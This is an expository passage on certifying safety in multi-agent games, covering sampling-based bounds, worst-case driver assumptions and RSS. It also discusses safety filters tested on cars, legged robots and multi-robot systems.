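For larger networks, statistical tests are often the only practical option. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ independent states from the set that a network claims is safe, simulate its controller from each, and count the failures $k$. They then look for a fraction $q$ large enough that, if this much of the set were unsafe, the probability of seeing only $k$ failures or fewer would be at most $\beta$:

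$$(1-q)^N + N q\,(1-q)^{N-1} + \dots + \binom{N}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{N-k} \le \beta.$$

With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $q$ of the claimed set is unsafe. This result comes from scenario optimisation, a theory of decisions based on random samples.

With no failures, the sum reduces to $(1-q)^N$. For 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence,

$$q = 1 - 0.001^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0007.$$

One failure would raise the bound to about 0.0009, and ten failures to about 0.0024. If the bound is too high, the tester can shrink the claimed set to the states with a larger computed margin and draw new samples. Each test adds a risk of a misleading sample, so ten tests at 99.9% confidence guarantee only 99% confidence overall. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by setting $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$. With that value, 10,000 samples without a failure give a bound of 0.0037.

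In a problem with three cars and nine variables, lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% to allow a few failures enlarged the certified set from 56% to 81% of the state space.

Conformal prediction reaches the same result by ranking the simulated scores. It gives an average probability of at most $(k+1)/(N+1)$ that the next state drawn will fail, which is about 0.0001 for 10,000 samples without a failure. This is lower than 0.0007 because it is an average over all the samples one might have drawn. Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods give the same formula when the bound must instead hold with 99.9% confidence.

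The tests also show how much of a computed winning set can be kept. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the network's original winning set passed at 99.99% safety. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on simulated scores, weighting optimistic errors a thousand times as heavily as cautious ones, and a set covering 19% of the state space passed. In Feng and colleagues' narrow-passage problem, the reinforcement learning method labeled 13.2% of all states as winning, but none of that set passed a test that allowed 1% failures. Their own method labeled 5.0% of states as winning, and 3.8% passed. For a drone with 13 variables that had to fly through a gate, their method labeled 3.7% as winning, and nearly all of that set passed.

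These bounds apply only to states drawn in the same way as the test states. If the unsafe states make up 0.07% of a uniform sample but 5% of the situations on a busy road, a car will meet them about 70 times as often as the bound suggests. An opponent may also steer towards these states on purpose.

### When the simulated opponent is too weak

Without an opponent, one successful simulation proves that a state is winning in the model. In a game, it proves only that the agent can beat the simulated opponent from that state. The best opponent is usually unknown, so testers use a simple rule or a learned strategy instead. Suppose the agent would lose to the best opponent from a fifth of the claimed states but never loses to the simulated one. Ten thousand simulations would still give a bound of 0.0007 on the fraction of losing states, and a million would give a lower one.

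Lin and Bansal use examples without an opponent and leave worst-case disturbances to later work. Givens and colleagues showed in experiments how much the choice of opponent can matter. They started the six-variable pursuit game from states that the known solution classifies as safe, and a safety filter took over the evader's steering whenever the network signalled danger. The table shows how often the evader was caught.

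| Network behind the filter | Pursuer heads straight for the evader | Pursuer uses a learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| ConDR | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| DeepReach | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 4.8% | 11.3% |

A test against the simpler pursuer would have understated the collision rate by a factor of two to four. The learned pursuer may not be the worst case either, since its strategy came from a single DeepReach network. In the three-variable version of the game, it caught the evader that used the DeepReach filter slightly less often than the simpler pursuer did.

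Testing the HJI inequality directly can avoid the need to simulate an opponent, because the Hamiltonian already contains the opponent's worst action. Givens and colleagues measured the violation of the inequality at 200,000 random states and times. If the violation were at most $\delta$ everywhere, shifting the threshold by $\delta T$ would give a true guarantee. The samples show only that, with 99.9% confidence, the violation stays below $\delta$ on 99% of the space, and a large violation in the remaining 1% could invalidate the shifted set.

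The methods differ in which opponents they cover and where they check:

| Method | Opponents covered | Where it checks | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | All within the limits | Every state on the edge | Depends on how one finds $B$ |
| Sum of squares | All within the limits | Every state, at separate times | 6 variables |
| Linear envelope | All within the limits | One starting state at a time | 15 variables |
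| SMT solver | All within the limits | Every state and time | 2 variables, no opponent |
| Certified plan | All within the limits | A region around each tested state | 12 variables |
| Sampled HJI inequality | All within the limits | Random states and times | 13 variables, no opponent |
| Sampled simulation | Only the simulated one | Random starting states | 13 variables |

### Certificates for an equilibrium

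For agents with different targets, the natural certificate is a bound on how much any of them could gain by deviating. If the strategies $\gamma^*$ give agent $i$ the objective $J^i(\gamma^*)$, its largest possible gain is

$$J^i(\gamma^*) - \inf_{\gamma^i} J^i(\gamma^i, \gamma^{-i*}).$$

In the crossing game, car A has an objective of −1 when it goes first. A proof that no strategy could bring this below −1.1 would show that A can gain at most 0.1 by changing its strategy. The proof needs an outer approximation, because it must rule out every strategy that does better than −1.1.

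Once the other agents' strategies are fixed, finding one agent's best deviation is a single-agent problem, so the weak-opponent difficulty no longer arises. The problem does not get smaller, because the other agents react to the joint state. At the T-intersection, the calculation still involves all twelve variables, and one would have to repeat it for each of the three agents. The SMT method provides the right kind of bound, but its published example has only two variables.

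In a finite model, a computer can solve this single-agent problem over all the states. The model checker by He and Parker finds equilibria in such models. For continuous games, neither Fridovich-Keil and colleagues nor Anthony and colleagues bound how much an agent can gain by deviating.

An easier property to certify would be that all agents succeed whenever each follows its strategy to within a small error. Li and colleagues' bound on deviations could be adapted for this by treating the agents' errors as the disturbance. The certificate would show that the three agents at the T-intersection succeed despite small mistakes, but not that each has a reason to follow its strategy.

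## Use on roads and on robots

The designer of a self-driving car has to decide how badly to assume other drivers may behave. The car may have no safe move if the designer assumes that any driver may attack at any time, but a safety guarantee that holds only when everybody cooperates is of little use.

### Between two hostile drivers

In *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) model a self-driving car in a single lane, with one human driver ahead and another behind. The joint state consists of the two gaps and the two relative speeds. They computed a set of safe states with only a hostile driver ahead, but found none with a second hostile driver behind, even though the self-driving car could accelerate and brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and the other cars at only 1.5.

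The better brakes don't help because the middle car cannot change the distance between the other two, so it gains room on one side only by losing it on the other. If the car ahead brakes and the car behind accelerates, each at 1.5 metres per second squared, their closing speed grows by 3 metres per second every second. Starting 60 metres apart at equal speeds, the outer cars would meet after 6.3 seconds.

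The opposite assumption, that the planner may also choose the pedestrian's movements, fails just as badly. If a car needs 10 metres to stop and a pedestrian is standing 8 metres ahead, the state counts as winning because the planner can make the pedestrian step aside.

Supporters of worst-case analysis reply that it covers the worst case within a stated set of conditions, called the operational design domain, rather than the worst thing anybody can imagine. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Gameplay Filters*. Similarly, a certified lift has to carry every load up to its limit, not just 95% of them, but nobody promises that it will carry more. On this view, the useful question is which conditions to include.

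*Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) argues that the worst case should include deliberate attacks, because researchers report dozens of attacks on in-vehicle electronics every year and a hacked car could brake or accelerate to cause a pile-up. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) gives a more general reason for caution, which is that a car cannot control what other drivers do. But the example of the squeezed car shows that verification has to leave out part of the worst case, and there are several ways to do so.

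### Limiting how long the hostility lasts

In Anthony and colleagues' simulation of the two-lane street, the oncoming driver is hostile only for a set reaction time, as when someone drifts across the centre line and then looks up. The other car got past when the reaction time was 1 second, but not when it was 2 seconds.

They adapted the idea from earlier work on defensive driving and changed when the hostile driver wins. The oncoming driver now also wins if the crash happens after the reaction time, provided it was already inevitable by then. Without this change, a driver who steers into the other lane just before the reaction time ends might count as harmless because the impact comes slightly after it.

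The main advantage of the assumption is that it is a single number with a clear meaning, which a designer can raise step by step to get increasingly defensive driving. Its weakness is that a single player controls both cars afterwards, so a driver who was just looking at a phone is modelled as recovering with perfect skill and in perfect coordination with the other car, when a startled driver may well swerve the wrong way.

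In the T-intersection simulation, no agent is ever hostile, and both cars and the pedestrian follow strategies from the same computation. The successful run therefore doesn't show what the cars would do if the pedestrian stopped halfway across to pick something up.

### Modelling the driver behind

Bahati and colleagues kept the driver ahead fully hostile but made the driver behind follow a standard model of human driving, the Intelligent Driver Model. In this model, the following car accelerates at the rate

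$$a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right], \qquad d^* = \max\Big\{0,\ vT + \frac{v\,c}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b_{\max}}}\Big\}.$$

Here $v$ is the follower's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $d$ the gap, $d^*$ the desired gap, and $c$ the speed at which the gap closes. The constants $a_{\max}$ and $b_{\max}$ limit acceleration and braking. The opponent no longer controls the pedals and can only choose the reaction time $T$.

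Suppose the follower is driving at 25 metres per second, wants to go 30, and is 20 metres behind, with both constants at 1.5. The most aggressive choice is $T = 0$. The follower then accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared when the gap is steady, but brakes gently once the gap closes at 2 metres per second. It can therefore tailgate the vehicle ahead but can't ram it. With this model, Bahati and colleagues found a set of safe states where there had been none.

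Rear drivers normally brake when they get close, and a car that ignored this could hardly drive in traffic. But a driver who has fallen asleep doesn't follow the model, and the guarantee then fails when it matters. Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that the model will miss some behaviour and that its accuracy depends on the driver. They describe the study as work in progress. It consists of numerical calculations for one scenario, with no test on recorded traffic.

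*Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) checks whether one fixed controller for the following car is safe when only the leading car's acceleration is unknown. The problem then has three variables, few enough to solve on a grid, but the result holds only for that controller.

### Rules about responsibility

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, doesn't try to predict other drivers. It lays down what each of them has to do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the smallest permitted gap between two cars in the same lane:

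$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 A\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + A\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}.$$

The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the front car may brake at up to $b_{\text{front}}$ without warning, and that the rear car may keep accelerating at up to $A$ for a reaction time $\rho$ before it must brake at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. For two cars at 25 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $A = 2$, $b_{\text{rear}} = 4$ and $b_{\text{front}} = 8$, the gap must be at least 58 metres.

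The rule works much like a barrier certificate for two cars in a lane. It needs no grid or training, and a regulator can read it. It also covers a car squeezed between two others, since the rear driver is responsible for the gap behind and the middle car only has to keep its distance from the car ahead. No cars collide if everybody obeys the rules and the constants are right.

The objection to RSS is that a car can be blameless and still be in a crash. If the driver behind breaks the rule, the middle car still gets crushed. RSS requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another, but it can't guarantee that this will be possible. A strict winning set would exclude states where the car could be trapped this way, so the squeezed car's winning set is empty, even though RSS lets it drive.

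### Learning the limits

Recorded traffic is an obvious source for the constants. If drivers in the recordings hardly ever brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, using 6 for $b_{\text{front}}$ instead of 8 cuts the required gap from 58 to 45 metres. Tighter bounds also enlarge a computed safe set, because they give the opponent a smaller range of actions. The case for them is strong on a busy motorway, where other drivers will move into a 58-metre gap.

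Recordings are worst at capturing the rarest behaviour, which matters most. If drivers brake harder than 6 once in 100,000 kilometres on average, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 kilometres of recordings contain no example. People may also behave differently around a robot car than the drivers in the data did, for example by cutting in front of it once they learn that it always gives way.

Another approach tightens the limits during the drive. A car might begin by allowing for the full range of a pedestrian's movements, then rule some out after seeing the pedestrian sit on a bench. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes filters that adjust their operating assumptions as the robot becomes more or less certain about a person. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* mentions a method that solves a reach-avoid game over the robot's belief about what type of opponent it faces. When the belief is part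 of the joint state, the robot can also plan for what it is about to learn. It might slow down slightly because one more second of watching will show whether the pedestrian means to cross.

This is probably closest to how people drive, but it adds variables to a problem that already has too many. A hostile agent can also exploit it. In the pursuit game with hidden speeds, attackers gained by moving slowly at first, and a driver could similarly behave well until the car becomes less cautious. Pedestrians can have the same effect innocently, by changing their minds. Keeping a hostile type among the possibilities protects against this, but the dangerous region then shrinks less.

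### How a safety filter works

Whatever limits the designer chooses, the usual way to apply the result is a safety filter, which leaves an ordinary controller in charge and overrides it when safety is about to be lost. The ordinary controller can be anything, including a person or a neural network that nobody has verified. For a task that only requires avoiding failure, the value $V$ is at most 0 in the safe set, and the filter repeats these steps many times a second:

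1. Estimate the joint state from the sensors.
2. Take the action that the ordinary controller proposes.
3. Find the highest value of $V$ that the other agents could force before the next check if the robot carried out this action.
4. If this value is comfortably below 0, carry out the action.
5. Otherwise, carry out the action of the safe strategy, which keeps $V$ as low as possible against the worst opponent.

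The earlier barrier certificate for a car and a pedestrian, $B = v^2/10 + v/5 - d$, can replace $V$. The car travels at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian may walk towards it at 1 metre per second, and the filter checks every tenth of a second.

| Action the driver proposes | Filter accepts it from a distance of |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 13.8 m |
| Keep the same speed | 13.1 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 12.0 m |

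Further away than 13.8 metres, the driver can choose any of these actions. At 12 metres, the only acceptable one is full braking.

This kind of filter interferes as little as possible, but it interferes abruptly. A smoother version limits how fast the state may approach the edge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes it as the filter that changes the proposed command by the smallest amount that meets the limit. With $u_{\text{nom}}$ for the proposed command,

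$$\text{minimise } \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B \cdot f(x,u) \le -\gamma B.$$

Inside the safe set, $B$ is negative, so the right-hand side allows $B$ to rise, but more slowly as it nears 0. In the example with $\gamma = 1$ and the pedestrian walking at full speed, at 23 metres the car may no longer accelerate, at 20 metres it must brake at 1.4 metres per second squared, and at 12 metres it must brake at its maximum of 5. A larger $\gamma$ makes the filter act later and harder.

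*Physical AI* also lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics. The state estimate has to be fresh, because at a closing speed of 11 metres per second the gap shrinks by 2.2 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. The filter also needs a fallback for when the optimisation finds no solution, and a rule for handing control back. Without that rule, it may switch back and forth at the edge many times a second.

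### A filter that expects help

The filter of Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin solves two games each time it plans, instead of using a table of values. In their example, a car shares an intersection with another car and a pedestrian. The first game describes ordinary driving, and in the second the car's only objective is to keep its distance from the others. The car follows the ordinary plan until that plan brings it close to the other car or the pedestrian, then switches to the strategy from the second game. In the simulation, the car avoided a collision this way, and the safe strategy kept it much further from the others than the ordinary one did. Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin had deliberately given distance less weight in the ordinary game so that the filter would need to intervene.

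Both games assume that every agent follows the equilibrium, so the filter relies on some help from the other two. Constant replanning also rules out a general guarantee of safety. For example, a car heading for an obstacle can safely pass it on either side, but if the solver keeps switching sides each time it replans, the car drives straight into the obstacle, even though every plan was safe. A filter that uses one fixed value function avoids this problem because it accepts an action only if the state stays inside the same safe set.

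### Simulating a contest before each action

A walking robot has far too many variables for a table. The model that Nguyen and colleagues use for four-legged robots has 36, and it controls 12 joints. Their gameplay filter replaces the table with a short simulated contest that runs while the robot walks:

1. In the simulation, the ordinary controller acts for one step while a learned adversary pushes the robot.
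2. A learned safe strategy then takes over, still under attack.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the real robot carries out the proposed action.
4. If it falls, or does not reach the stance in time, the safe strategy takes over the real robot.

Since the simulation may take longer than one control step, the filter can also decide for several steps at a time. The two strategies come from an extended version of ISAACS, which trains a controller and an adversary against each other.

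In this reach-avoid game, the target is a stance the robot can hold indefinitely. A short simulation therefore errs on the side of caution, because the filter overrides a robot that hasn't yet reached the stance. A filter that only checks for falls would accept a robot that is already toppling but hasn't touched the ground when the simulation ends. In simulated tests, the filter with a target prevented every fall even when it simulated only 10 steps ahead, though it intervened more often. With short horizons, the filter without a target did worse than no filter.

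Nguyen and colleagues trained the strategies for pushes of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. People pulled on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 in the laboratory while it walked. The robot also crossed irregular ground, which the training hadn't included.

| | Runs without a fall, pulling | Pulls withstood | Runs without a fall, irregular ground | Time to cross irregular ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
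| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41 s |
| Filter using a learned value | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 34 s |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16 s |

In the three runs where the robot fell with the gameplay filter, the pull had peaked at 52.7 newtons or more, so the robot never fell when the pull stayed within the training limit. Nguyen and colleagues write that the filter doesn't interfere disproportionately. That is fair in comparison with the other filter, but the last column shows that on irregular ground the robot took two and a half times as long with the gameplay filter as with no filter.

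On a second robot, a Unitree Go2, the filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs. The manufacturer's walking controller prevented a fall in 7 of 10, so the filter's advantage is small, although the filtered robot withstood one pull of 215 newtons.

In the hardest test, which was simulated, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter. The robot completed only 3% of 1,000 games without falling, compared with 84 to 89% under random pushes. A person pulling on a rope is more like the random pushes than like the trained adversary, so the laboratory results are probably weak evidence about the worst case. The filter relies on a single simulated contest, which proves safety only if the adversary in it is the worst possible one. Nguyen and colleagues rightly advise against relying on the method alone in systems where a failure could be catastrophic.

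### When several robots run filters

If each robot's filter keeps it safe whatever the others do, any number of robots can run their filters at once without knowing what the other filters will decide. But such filters need a great deal of room, and there may be no safe state at all, as the example of the squeezed car shows. Designers therefore let the robots share responsibility for staying apart, but then the safe moves can conflict.

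Suppose two robots driving towards each other must brake at a combined 6 metres per second squared, and their safety filters split this equally. If one robot can brake at only 2, its filter has no solution, although a split of 4 and 2 would work. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) gives an exact test for such situations. The test shows whether retuning the filters would resolve the conflict, whether the robots need stronger motors, or whether only a new division of responsibility will help. A linear program then finds the best division. With this division, the robots achieved most of what a single central filter could and broke the safety limits much less often than with two simpler rules. None of the tests used hardware.

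A robot among several others can also face demands that no division satisfies. For example, it may have to brake at 4 or more to avoid the robot ahead, but at no more than 2 to avoid being hit by the one behind. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) reports that such conflicts can arise in crowds and leave the controller without a solution. Its remedy pulls the robots back towards the safe set after a violation, which is more useful for small laboratory robots than for cars.

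Even when every filter has a solution, the robots may get stuck. Two robots that drive straight at each other both stop at the edge of the safe set, so they avoid a collision but never reach their goals. According to *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), a small nudge can free them, but they may fall back into the same deadlock. The paper identifies which arrangements of robots can deadlock and gives a strategy for freeing them, tested with two and three robots in simulation and on small Khepera-IV laboratory robots.

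A fixed order of priority prevents deadlock, but it makes one robot always wait. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) soften the order by using a table of numbers that sets how strongly each robot yields to each of the others. They prove that deadlock can't occur if the table and the ordinary controllers meet certain conditions. Their filter may violate its limit slightly when this is unavoidable, but the proof bounds the violation, so a somewhat larger safety margin absorbs it. Tuning the filter can't remove the violation entirely, because the robots' braking power is limited. In simulation, the method also coped with robots that had failed. Somebody still has to fill in the table, which is easy for one company's warehouse and much harder for cars from different manufacturers.

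### A game against a person

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2 robot with a safety filter play a game against a human in a laboratory. The attacker must reach a line before time runs out, and the defender must stop it. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Because a plain collision margin doesn't determine who is at fault when two players collide, the rules assign fault to the one that was closing in faster.

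They first trained a filter against an adversary, then trained the playing strategy with the filter switched on, so the robot could learn which moves the filter would block and avoid proposing them. In ten rounds as attacker, it reached the line 7 times and broke a safety rule twice. In ten rounds as defender, it held the line 7 times and broke a rule once. The best of the robots trained without a filter won 5 rounds as attacker, breaking the rules 4 times, and 6 as defender, breaking them twice. With ten rounds per role, these differences could easily be due to chance.

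The simulations are larger, and they support training robots with the filter rather than adding it afterward. When Wu and colleagues added the finished filter to robots that had learned without it, the effect depended on the game. In a symmetric version, where both robots try to reach a line, those robots became safer but won about as often as before. In the attack-and-defence version, the best of them became no safer, and its win rate fell from 68% to 46%. The filter kept interrupting the robots because they kept proposing unsafe moves. The robot that had trained with the filter won 78% of its games in that version.

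Wu and colleagues also prove that if both players have perfect filters, which block every unsafe action and no safe one, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among all safe strategies in the original game. Their tests did not meet this condition. Their filter was not perfect, since the robot broke a safety rule in 12% of the simulated attack-and-defence games, and the human in the trial had no filter.

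### Other robots, and a car on a track

Several recent trials with four-legged robots each test one part of the problem. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) tested the same filter on a Unitree Go1 among obstacles the robot hadn't seen before, using ordinary controllers built from three route planners and three walking methods. In *MAGICS* (2024), a robot trained against an adversary withstood pulling forces more consistently than one trained with an ordinary form of robust training, both in simulation and on hardware.

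*Winning a Won Game* (2026) has the clearest example of why the task matters. A Go2 robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, in simulation and on hardware. A filter that only prevented failure hardly ever let the robot complete the jump, because staying on the near side is safe. A reach-avoid filter often got it across but then let it fall on landing, because the plain reach-avoid objective does not cover what happens after arrival. A filter that also required the robot to stay safe after arrival did much better than both in 1,000 simulated jumps with pushes of up to 30 newtons.

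Drones have flown against each other and past a remotely steered humanoid, and have overtaken a rival at a gate, all in laboratories.

In the trial closest to road use, Dallas and colleagues let a human driver race a full-size car around a small oval with 20-metre straights and turns of 12-metre radius. Failure meant leaving the track, which extended 3 metres to either side of the centre line. The filter used a learned value function in the smooth form with $\gamma = 0.1$ and needed about 3 milliseconds per decision.

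On the straights, the filter interfered little with the driver. Before the turns, it cut the motor torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres, and the car slowed from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second. Following the centre of the turn at 13.5 metres per second would require a sideways acceleration of about 1.5 g, more than ordinary tyres can provide, while at 9.7 metres per second it requires 0.8 g. The filter had to look ahead because braking only at the track's edge would have been too late.

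Near the edge, the filter also changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians, when the wheels can turn by only 0.71, so the driver was sometimes hardly steering. The car stayed on the track throughout. In one turn the driver steered too little, and a later simulation using only the driver's commands took the car off the track. The simulation's result depends on the accuracy of its vehicle model, but it is reasonable evidence that the filter corrected a real mistake.

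None of these studies reports using a filter in public traffic. The racing trial took place on a closed course with no other vehicles, so it tested the filter only against the actions of the car's own driver.
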